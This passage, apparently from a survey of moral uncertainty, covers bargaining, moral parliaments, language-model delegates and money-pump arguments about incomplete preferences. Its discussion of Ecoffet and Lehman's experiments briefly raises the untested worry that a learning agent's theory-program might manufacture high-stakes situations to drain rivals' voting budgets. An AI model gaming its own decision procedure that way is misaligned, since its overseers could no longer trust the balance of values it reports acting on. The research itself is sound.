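Bargaining resists fanaticism. In the earlier example, MEC narrowly recommends Y to an agent with 0.99 credence in a theory that favours X by 10 and 0.01 in a second that favours Y by 1,000. If disagreement gives each theory its worse option, the Nash solution picks X with probability 0.99. Raising the second theory's stakes to a billion wouldn't change this, since it would only rescale that theory's scores.

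The protection depends on the disagreement point, however. Suppose that on the first theory disagreement would be worse than Y by 1,000, while on the second it would be exactly as bad as X. The first theory now has so much to lose that the Nash solution is to choose Y for certain, although the agent is 99% sure that X is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens. Multiply two ratios:

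- the first theory's loss from getting Y instead of X, divided by its gain from Y over disagreement;
- the second theory's gain from Y over disagreement, divided by its gain from Y over X.

Y wins outright if the second theory's credence divided by the first's is greater than the product of the two ratios. Here the credences give 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the product is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so Y wins. They find it unclear whether real cases that raise worries about fanaticism meet this condition.

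Like normalisation, bargaining does nothing about small chances of huge payoffs within a single theory, such as the slight chance that insects are sentient.

### One decision at a time, or all together

A more damaging problem for the Nash approach is that its recommendations depend on how the agent divides up its decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to local homeless people and giving it to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

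| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |

If the representatives bargain over both decisions together, they agree to let two die and fund extinction work, each conceding the decision that matters less to their theory. If they bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected score is 0 on both theories, compared with 9 on both under the joint bargain. MEC recommends the same options either way, provided that the two issues are separable according to both theories.

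Bargaining one choice at a time also fails Gustafsson's test, in which an argument is about to raise the agent's credence in one of two theories to 0.6. If the representatives start bargaining only after the argument, with each theory's worse option as the disagreement point, they take the risky option with probability 0.6. Before the argument, this plan is worth 3.64 on each theory, less than the 4 from always playing safe. Representatives who settled the whole plan in advance would choose the safe option.

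No human can plan every decision of their life at once, so any practical version has to use smaller problems. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of these problems needn't be arbitrary. They take an agent's options to be the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination, so she should bargain over both decisions together. This seems right for her, but it doesn't help with decisions an agent can't foresee. It also means that two agents with the same values and opportunities may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

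In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of MEC. In the published 2024 paper, they leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than MEC with a normalisation based on the spread of each theory's scores.

### Dividing the money first

Many people who can't decide between two causes give something to both. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Giving 60% of the money to health and 40% to climate seems a natural response.

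MEC rarely recommends splitting the money. Suppose that on each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the charity that theory favours as at the other, and that the units are comparable. If h per cent goes to health, the expected total good is 0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h, so all the money should go to health. MEC would recommend a split if, for example, extra donations to each charity did less and less good at the right rate.

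The Nash solution gives 60/40 if the value of donations rises linearly and the disagreement point is either the worst available scores or the random dictator lottery. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it does so for the wrong reason. The Nash product depends only on each theory's expected score, so giving everything to health with probability 0.6 scores the same as splitting the money. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with a lottery for the whole sum.

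Lloyd adds that the split changes if one theory is risk-averse. If the health theory's utility is the square root of its share, random dictator bargaining gives health only about half the money. With the worst available scores as the disagreement point, health gets about 43%. A risk-averse bargainer accepts a smaller share to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should affect what the banker gives.

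His alternative first divides the resources among the theories. He models each theory as a property owner who receives a share equal to the agent's credence in it and can spend that share or trade with the others. The banker's two owners have nothing to trade, so they spend their own shares and she splits her giving 60/40. Plant (2022) independently sketched a similar "internal bargaining" approach in *Wheeling and dealing*. Plant connects it with "worldview diversification", the practice of putting significant resources behind every worldview that one finds plausible. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy advocated this practice.

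Trade becomes useful when the owners would undo each other's work. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and in anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. One owner would fund a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity, and the two donations would cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets, however. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are

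- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m;
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

Both theories score 0 if each owner spends half the money on its favourite charity, and 3 if all the money goes to malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the plain Nash product with the proportional split as the disagreement point, so all the money goes to malaria nets.

Plant suggests that a theory with far more resources might refuse to compromise, accepting that the other will cancel out a little of its work. But on the figures above, a smaller deal still helps both. Suppose Jane has 80% credence in utilitarianism. Spending separately would give utilitarianism a score of 6, so its owner won't agree to put everything into malaria nets. But if each owner moves the same sum from its favourite charity to malaria nets, the cancelling donations shrink and both theories gain. Maximising the Nash product sends about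 56% of the money to the fertility charity and 44% to malaria nets.

Dividing money among theories in proportion to credence also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Plant estimates that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view that the rich must give most of their money away, and 90% in common-sense morality, would give away roughly a tenth of their money. A religion that the agent gives almost no credence gets almost none of the money, no matter how many souls are at stake.

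Lloyd tentatively uses a rule called Position Maximin to settle the terms of trade, instead of the Nash product, because the Nash product assumes that every theory follows expected utility, and some theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. Position Maximin considers only undominated outcomes that are no worse for any owner than disagreement. An owner's satisfaction with an outcome is the fraction of those outcomes that the owner ranks no higher than it, and the rule picks the outcome that makes the least satisfied owner as satisfied as possible. The rule needs only rankings, but because it counts outcomes, adding near-copies of one outcome can change the result, which is also an objection to the Borda rule. Lloyd acknowledges that, for divisible resources, the rule also needs a privileged way of measuring them, such as hours instead of hours squared.

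### Compromises that nobody ranks first

A simple proportional split gives bad advice in Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson. In these cases, the agent should choose an option it knows isn't the best, because any attempt at the best would be reckless. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, rising water threatens ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries trapped in another. The agent is evenly divided between Singer's view, which counts all the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which in this example gives a canary a quarter of the weight of a giraffe.

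| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the two shafts would kill every animal. When options are discrete, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead divide the chance to decide. Each theory's representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory, and the representatives can make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, Singer's representative expects (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and Kagan's expects (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. Both do better by agreeing that whoever wins will block neither shaft. If the two theories' units are comparable, MEC instead recommends saving the canaries, because that averages 12.5 and blocking neither shaft averages 12.

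The doctor's representatives would likewise compare the half-truth, C, with their tickets. With equal credences, each ticket is worth 0.5, so they would reject C if it were worth 0.4 and accept it if it were worth 0.7.

Sometimes no contract is possible, and the lottery decides. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another "wildly unattractive". They offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if there will be a draw, but the agent then does whatever the draw would most probably have selected. This spares the man, but it means a representative can reject a compromise for a chance it doesn't have. If the doctor has credence 0.45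 in kindness and 0.55 in the other theory, the kindness representative turns down C, worth 0.4, for a lottery ticket worth 0.45. The doctor then tells the blunt truth, and the kindness representative gets 0.

### Threats and entitlements

In ordinary negotiations, someone who can make failure worse for the other side gets a better deal. It would be strange for a moral theory to gain influence this way. The proportional disagreement point rules out the crudest threats because it assumes that each owner spends its share as its theory recommends, rather than in whatever way would hurt the others most.

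A theory can still gain from placing genuine value on something that another theory rates as very bad. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of getting 100 more later. The second theory would spend its later share on something worth 1 per unit to it and −16 per unit to the first theory. To prevent about half of that spending, the first theory's owner gives its entire present share to the second theory's preferred purchase. The deal raises the first theory's expected score from 0 to about 36 and the second's from 100 to about 115. Lloyd describes the deal as a kind of insurance, but it is closer to extortion if the second theory was not entitled to spend its share that way. If the members are real people who report their own values, nothing in the model prevents someone from pretending to want what the others dread.

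Plant also considers whether the theory with more credence might simply overpower the other. Someone with 60% credence that eating meat is permissible, and 40% that it is seriously wrong, would then order the meat. Plant replies that the theories will interact again, so the stronger one does better by giving way on meals and asking for something later, such as more charity work. Lloyd makes such deals explicit. In another of his examples, two theories share two budgets, and each theory most values a purchase that only one of the budgets can fund. Dividing both budgets equally gives each theory 750, while letting each control the budget it values more gives each 1,100.

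These replies assume that credence entitles a theory to a share of the resources. The main support for this assumption is the intuition about splitting donations. Lloyd points out that similar intuitions mislead investors. People whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and when the numbers are reversed they often put four-fifths into stocks. He reports that his intuition about the banker holds up much better on reflection than any intuition he has for spreading investments this way. His report is fairly weak evidence, especially since it doesn't distinguish a principle about moral theories from a habit of dividing things up.

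Some resources are also hard to divide. Plant notes that a student who splits a career between two fields may succeed in neither. Lloyd lets the owners trade working time for money, so one might take the whole career and the other most of the donations. If neither can afford to buy the other's time, both may prefer to take a well-paid job and divide the earnings.

Dividing resources by credence also affects whether the agent has reason to study ethics. Plant worries that an owner who expects its theory to lose credence would oppose further study. A coherent agent can't expect its credences to move in a particular direction, since it should already have moved them. But an owner who expects its theory to keep the same share on average may see no reason to spend resources on study. Lloyd answers that each owner is certain its own theory is true, and so expects an honest inquiry to vindicate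 it. In his example, a compromise gives each of two theories 900, while full control would give 1,000. Both owners would therefore sacrifice up to 100 for an infallible answer, which is also what MEC recommends.

Finally, bargaining ignores differences in stakes even when they are real. Suppose an agent moves its credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. This can change which option MEC selects, but not the result of any of the bargaining approaches. Lloyd accepts this because he denies that the stakes on different moral theories are comparable. That defence doesn't work for a committee of learned reward functions that all estimate one person's wishes in hours of her time. If a mistake would lose her a minute on one estimate and a year on another, the agent should take that difference into account, but a bargain between the two estimates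 would ignore it.

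## Parliaments and votes among the members

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined bargaining with voting in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, which came out of joint work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. The vote supplies the disagreement point that bargaining needs and a set of moral theories lacks, because delegates who can't strike a deal can still cast their ballots.

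Bostrom's example is an agent with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. Most of the agent's actions would be selfish, but the egoist delegates would make concessions on issues that the utilitarian delegates consider especially important. The agent might give part of its income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise act selfishly.

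Under ordinary majority rule, the egoists would have no reason to concede anything, because their 90% of the delegates can win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning, which gives even a small group something to trade. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this. The agent therefore never has to follow a random draw that favours a very unlikely theory. The second version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' lottery uses the same method.

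Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor and said it was probably not exactly right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who studied bargaining but not voting, call the parliamentary approach "extremely underspecified".

### Voting as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord (2021) fill in some of the rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Under what they call proportional chances voting, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Like Bostrom, they would have the delegates believe in this lottery, while the option with the largest share actually wins. A majority can't ignore everyone else under this lottery, since any option with votes might win. Because every vote changes the odds, even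 a large majority can gain by finding an option that the minority will accept.

Suppose the doctor has credence 0.6 in honesty and 0.4 in kindness, and the parliament has 100 seats. If the 60 honesty delegates vote for the blunt truth A and the 40 kindness delegates vote for the comforting falsehood B, the two groups expect scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Moving every vote to the half-truth C, which scores 0.4 on both members, would lower the honesty delegates' score by 0.2 and leave the kindness delegates' score unchanged, so the honesty delegates have no reason to agree to it. Moving only some of the votes to C doesn't help either. A's scores on the two members add up to 1, as do B's, but C's add up to 0.8, so every vote moved to C lowers the two groups' combined expected score.

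If C scores 0.7 on both members, both groups gain by agreeing on it. The honesty delegates go from 0.6 to 0.7 and the kindness delegates from 0.4 to 0.7. The honesty delegates might hold out for a deal in which some of them still vote for A. But if the two groups keep bargaining until no further change helps both, C gets at least 58 votes, so it also wins the real count.

Under simple majority rule, the honesty delegates would choose A in both cases. They would do so even if C scored 0.99 on both members, because A gives them 1 and they can pass it without other delegates' votes.

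A deal that benefits both groups under the imaginary lottery can hurt one of them in the real count. Suppose C scores 0.55 on both members. The honesty delegates won't agree to C as a certain outcome, because they expect 0.6 without a deal. But under the lottery, both groups gain if A keeps between 12 and 27 votes and C gets the rest. C then wins the real count outright, and honesty gets 0.55, which is less than its delegates would have accepted.

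In that example, the parliament also compromises where MEC would not, since A has the higher weighted sum of the same scores, 0.6 to 0.55. Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage of the parliament. They also suggest that some parliaments could recommend options below the straight line between A and B, which MEC can never do. But delegates who maximise their expected scores reject C at 0.4, which is below that line, so proportional chances voting has the same limit as MEC here unless the delegates are risk-averse.

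Without scores for the options, it is hard to predict what deal the delegates would make. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, listed from most to least beneficial to her. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 for one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10 for one that counts all animals, and 20 for a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord think curry is the most plausible result, since nobody strongly objects to it. But curry is the worst option for the 40 delegates who count only humans, so they would lose by agreeing to it unless they got something in return on another motion. Linguine seems at least as likely, since it is the second choice of those 40 delegates and the first choice of another 30, the pork rule permits it, and only 10 delegates strongly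 object.

### Agendas, seats and threats

Whoever chooses the order of the votes may be able to choose the result. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories. One ranks the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If the parliament votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, Z wins. Starting with Y against Z makes X win, and starting with Z against X makes Y win.

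Newberry and Ord regard such circular verdicts as a major theoretical defect. They would use common sense to choose the motions, but this leaves open whether Kira's parliament should vote on one dinner, all her dinners, or her whole life. As with Jenny's two decisions, a wider motion gives the delegates more to trade.

Seats follow credence, so counting near-identical theories separately doesn't by itself give them more seats. Ten versions of utilitarianism with 9% credence each get the same 90 seats as a single theory with 90%. This works well if all the versions recommend the same option, but small differences between them can make them lose the vote. Suppose the doctor's 60% credence in honesty is split equally between two versions that recommend slightly different wordings of the blunt truth. On each version, its own wording scores 1, the other wording 0.99 and the falsehood 0. Delegates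 who believe the lottery will decide the outcome have no reason to unite behind one wording, since the truth has a 60% chance either way and one group would have to give up its favourite. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the falsehood wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30, whereas delegates who knew the real rule would have united behind one wording.

Delegates might also vote for something they don't want in order to frighten the others. Suppose the doctor could tell an elaborate lie that scores 0.9 on kindness and −3 on honesty. The kindness delegates could threaten to vote for it instead of B. Carrying out the threat would lower their own expected score by only 0.04, but it would lower the honesty delegates' from 0.6 to −0.6. The honesty delegates would do better to give in and let B win for certain, which leaves them with 0.

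Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to rules of this kind, raises the question of whether to permit extortion and how to prohibit it formally. It also quotes MacAskill's point that theories are not agents, so they can't hide how they rank the options. Someone who imagines a parliament can therefore stipulate that the delegates don't bluff. Requiring delegates always to vote for their favourite would go too far, because it would also rule out compromises. It would be enough to assume that every delegate votes for its favourite if talks fail, just as Lloyd's owners spend their shares as their theories recommend.

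### Trolley problems with a voting budget

Delegates who care more about some decisions than others may want to save their votes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* with software agents that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. One theory was utilitarian and counted all harm. The other was deontological, judging actions by rules, and counted only harm the agent caused.

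In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a budget of votes for the whole episode. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, not the Nash bargaining solution.) At each step, the programs cast votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the highest total.

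When an episode contained one trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Both programs used all their votes because there was no later decision to save them for. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs learned to save votes if the first mattered little. The number of people at risk then began to affect the result.

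Another task offered a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley. The side with more credence got its favourite option, as under simple majority rule. Nash voting did occasionally divert the trolley when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face, because they could not counter each other's votes as exactly.

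Ecoffet and Lehman also tried variance voting, which leaves no room for tactics. It calculates how much each action is worth on each theory, applies variance normalisation, and takes a sum weighted by credence. This method readily found the compromise. If we treat the task as a single choice with ten people on the track, it diverts the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.23 and 0.88.

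Its weakness appeared when they added a "doomsday" button worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. An agent following either theory would never press it. But the button increased the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing, much as the pointless rat experiment changed the grant-maker's decision. Adding the button did not affect Nash voting in this way.

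Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a single voter decides everything under any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, and ignores irrelevant alternatives. Variance voting violates the last condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the second, by sometimes picking options that every theory likes less than another, but they don't prove it.

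These experiments used tiny worlds and scores that the researchers chose by hand, and Nash voting was often unstable in training. They illustrate how the rules differ but are little evidence of how an agent would behave in a realistic setting. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise a worry that they didn't test. Letting votes carry over makes an agent more sensitive to stakes, but a theory's program might learn to create situations in which its rivals have a lot to lose, so that they use up their budgets and can't oppose it later.

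### Dividing a donor's budget

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduced software that lets donors try out several of these rules. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, such as Kantianism or a utilitarianism that counts all animals. The software scores each of 19 hypothetical charitable projects on each worldview by combining what the project achieves with how much the worldview values it, and then divides a budget by the method the user selects.

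Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the tool, used it to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Following a 2019 survey of the movement, it gave utilitarians about two-thirds of the seats. The parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, with these results:

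| Method | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Dividing the budget by credence, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

The worldviews, seats and projects were the same each time, so the method alone produced these differences. But some of the differences come from how the designers set up each method. In ranked-choice voting, the delegates rank single projects and eliminate the least popular until one has a majority, so the result can't be a mix of projects. In approval voting, they vote on ways of dividing the whole budget, and each delegate approves every division it values at least 80% as much as its ideal one. The tool also assumes that extra money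 for a project does less and less good, which favours spreading the money across projects.

Bargaining changed little because the delegates rarely reached deals. According to Rethink Priorities, two delegates with different first choices can compromise on a shared second choice if each values that option more than half as much as its first choice.

The results also depended on factual assumptions. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, the researchers made the assumed benefits of a project to raise awareness of threats to humanity ten times larger. MEC and Nash bargaining then favoured the project, but approval voting still didn't. Equal seats also bring back the problem of counting theories, because a family of views gets more seats if the designers divide it into more worldviews. A later application, Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, used invented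 public health projects with effects of roughly equal size so that the results would depend on values.

### Language models as delegates

A language model can argue for a moral theory in words, so no one has to write the theory as a table of scores. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) discusses having a powerful AI simulate a parliament of this kind to decide how to act. Hendrycks thinks this would make catastrophic outcomes less likely but would not guarantee good ones.

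*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) gives a detailed design with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question. The other delegates then revise it in turn, trying to bring it closer to their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest. To discourage delegates from just pleasing everyone, the training rewards a winning revision only if it also scores well on the delegate's own theory. At the end, every delegate scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the winner is chosen by the highest credence-weighted total rather than by a vote.

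They tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates would reach good compromises. They showed three chatbots 40 answers that people had scored on each of the three theories, then had the chatbots score 20 more. The squared errors were 35% to 72% lower than when the same chatbots gave one score for all three. This was an easy comparison, since one number can't match three different targets.

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, had three language-model agents debate moral dilemmas as stakeholders: the person who had to decide, the person most affected, and a third party. With a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in only 6% of debates. Letting them propose new actions raised this to 9%. When a moderator, also a language model, combined their positions into one proposal, no agent rejected it, but each wanted a different change. The moderator then wrote all the requested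 changes into a new proposal and had the agents accept or reject it. All three accepted it in 78 of the 82 debates that reached this vote, or 95%.

The jump from 9% to 95% shows how much power the author of the motion can have. The agents had no rival proposal to vote for, so they might not have chosen this one over others. Eighteen of the 100 debates produced no proposal to vote on. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement between simulated stakeholders is not consent from real ones.

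Language models may also agree too easily. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a study of how such agents form coalitions, cites earlier work on "silent agreement", in which agents give in to the majority's answer. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated how acceptable a decision was, and their ratings were more utilitarian after a group discussion than after thinking alone. If discussion pushes models towards one theory, a delegate for another theory may stop representing it properly, and the seats will no longer reflect the agent's credences.

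Some designers don't try to make the delegates agree. *KITA AI* (2026) describes a system whose agents each have a social background and an explicit ethical framework. The paper contrasts this system with ADEPT, an earlier one in which simulated ethicists debated a medical triage case. KITA AI treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting, and shows the user the possible outcomes of each position under several value systems. A person then makes the decision, so the debate doesn't have to end in a vote.

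## Whether a chain of choices can lead to a sure loss

A parliament can outvote some of its members, but a more cautious agent could let each member veto any swap that would make that member worse off. The doctor then sends whichever letter is already drafted, because the honesty member vetoes a swap from the blunt letter A to the comforting letter B, and the kindness member vetoes the reverse.

No series of swaps can leave such an agent with something dominated by what it started with. Each swap maintains or raises the score on every utility function in the set, so the final option scores at least as high as the first on all of them. This holds even if the agent doesn't plan ahead or remember earlier offers.

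Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, shows that veto committees can represent a wide range of preferences. In his example, an agent prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese pizza, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. If an agent has finitely many options, and no series of swaps, each for an option it prefers, leads back to the option it started with, some veto committee has exactly the same preferences.

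To build the committee, we plot the options in a space with enough dimensions that one option is higher than another on every dimension exactly when the agent prefers it. Each dimension gives one member's scores. The smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension of the preferences, is also the smallest number of members the committee needs. The pizza agent needs two, one for each topping. It would need three if there were a third topping that it also wanted more of. Two members are enough even for a hundred options that are all incomparable, because the members can rank them in opposite orders, as the doctor's members do with A, C and B.

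Wentworth's result covers only options whose outcomes are certain, and he calls the extension to uncertainty an open problem. The multi-utility theorem gives a similar representation for lotteries, but doesn't determine what an agent does when it can't compare two of them. When Wentworth's agent can't compare two options, it stays where it is. He compares it to a financial market, which in general has no single utility function because its trades depend on how much wealth each trader has. No trader will give wealth away for nothing, so the market never moves directly from one distribution of wealth to another.

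In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley made a similar assumption about people who can't put exact probabilities on events. He assumed that they leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability they take seriously, and he called this inertia.

Inertia makes the result depend on the starting point, so whoever sets the default has a good deal of power over the outcome. A large and varied committee may make almost no swaps, since its members will rarely all accept the same one.

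Vetoes can also make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose the doctor has A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for the improved truth A+, at (1.1, 0.1). Both members prefer A+ to A. But member 2 would block the swap from B to A+, so member 1 blocks the swap from A to B, and the doctor keeps A. The members could reach A+ by agreeing in advance to allow both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) is about contracts between members.

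### Trading down through an incomparable option

An agent that follows maximality may accept swaps that a veto would block. This exposes it to a money pump, a series of choices that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Let A− be a clumsier version of the blunt truth that scores 0.1 lower on each member, at (0.9, −0.1). A dominates A−, but B is incomparable with both. The doctor may therefore swap A for B, and then B for A−, since neither option dominates the other in either swap. The doctor ends up with A− but could have kept A.

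E-admissibility has the same weakness if the agent applies it to one swap at a time. If w is the weight on honesty, B is at least as good as A when w is at most 0.5, and A− is at least as good as B when w is at least 0.55. The rule therefore permits each swap, even though no single weighting supports both.

This pump is non-forcing, because the doctor's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. The doctor could keep A or stop at B. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up only trading B for A.

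Agents whose preferences run in a circle face something worse. Suppose an agent has X and prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It would also give up a little to have X instead of Y, so it prefers X−, a slightly worse version of X, to Y. Someone makes it three offers, all of which it knows about in advance:

1. Take X− and stop, or go on.
2. Take Y and stop, or go on.
3. Take Z, or keep X.

The agent can work out that it would take Z at step 3. So at step 2 it is really choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between X− and Y and takes X−, although refusing every offer would have left it with X. This pump is forcing even for an agent that looks ahead.

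Dominance is never circular, so this money pump can't work on a committee's own preferences. It can work on an agent that rescales the members' scores separately for each choice and then adds them up, because that method can produce circular recommendations.

### From caution to a forced loss

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational even though the pump from A to B to A− doesn't force anyone to lose. An agent that ends up with A− has paid for something it could have kept for free, and he assumes a rational agent never does this. If the agent's preferences are rational, one of its choices must have been a mistake. Swapping B for A− can't have been the mistake, because A was no longer available by then and a lost option shouldn't affect a later choice. So the mistake must have been giving up A.

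He then argues that giving up A is a mistake even if the agent would later keep B. Whether a choice is rational now can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will actually do. An agent that knows it will be able to swap B for A− should therefore keep A.

This caution protects the agent from the pump above, but Gustafsson uses it to build another. The new pump adds A−−, which is slightly worse than A−, and B−, which is slightly worse than B. The doctor starts with A again and knows all the offers in advance.

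| Step | Accept and stop with | If the doctor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (0.9, −0.1) | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | A−− (0.8, −0.2) | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | B (0, 1) | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | B− (−0.1, 0.9) | Keep A (1, 0) |

At step 4, A and B− are incomparable, so the doctor might choose either. Refusing B at step 3 could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, but not to anything better than B, so a cautious doctor takes B. At step 2, the doctor therefore chooses between A−− and B, which are incomparable, and might choose either. Refusing A− at step 1 could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, but not to anything better than A−, so the cautious doctor takes A−. Refusing all four offers would have left the doctor with A.

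Given Gustafsson's assumptions, this pump is forcing, and he concludes that rational preferences must be complete. His most important assumption is that only the options still available should affect a choice. Without it, the doctor could have a reason to keep A at step 4, and the argument would fail.

### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a policy, now known as the Caprice Rule, that gives an agent a reason to refuse the losing trade. An agent following it never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. A doctor who has swapped A for B then refuses A−, because it is worse than A, which the doctor gave up. In the four-step version, a doctor who has refused B won't take B− at step 4, and so keeps A.

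Following the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out Y, as worse than X, when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity. The agent would have known that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so it wouldn't have turned X down. A committee always meets the transitivity condition, because dominance is transitive.

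Read literally, the policy restricts choices based only on what the doctor has already turned down. At step 1 the doctor hasn't turned anything down, so the policy doesn't rule out taking A−. The doctor must also look ahead and see that refusing every offer is a workable plan that ends with A. The doctor needs to look ahead too when they have A and could reach A+ by way of B, because comparing whole plans shows that keeping A is worse than going on to A+.

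Gustafsson considers a similar policy he calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to do something else. He grants that if rationality required this policy, his argument for completeness would fail, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan. A doctor who planned to keep A never ranked A above B−. The doctor left B− out of the plan only because B was better, and B is no longer available by step 4.

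He objects more strongly to forms of resolute choice that require more. If an agent follows a plan it would now prefer to abandon, it acts against everything it currently cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the old ones were a problem. An agent using maximin faces this difficulty when it tries to keep to a plan after a coin toss. A committee that can't compare two options avoids it, because it only has to pick one and may as well pick the one that fits its plan.

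Gustafsson's reply seems right about step 4 considered alone, where the doctor may choose B−. But an agent that is free to choose either option is also free to use a rule to decide between them. Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, and the answer doesn't depend on whether breaking the rule would be irrational. If an agent reliably follows the rule and looks ahead, the money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences.

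### Petersen's results

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule and proves when it works. The rule starts from strong maximality, which comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under strong maximality, an agent first removes every option that it likes strictly less than another available option. It then removes any option it considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until nothing more can be removed.

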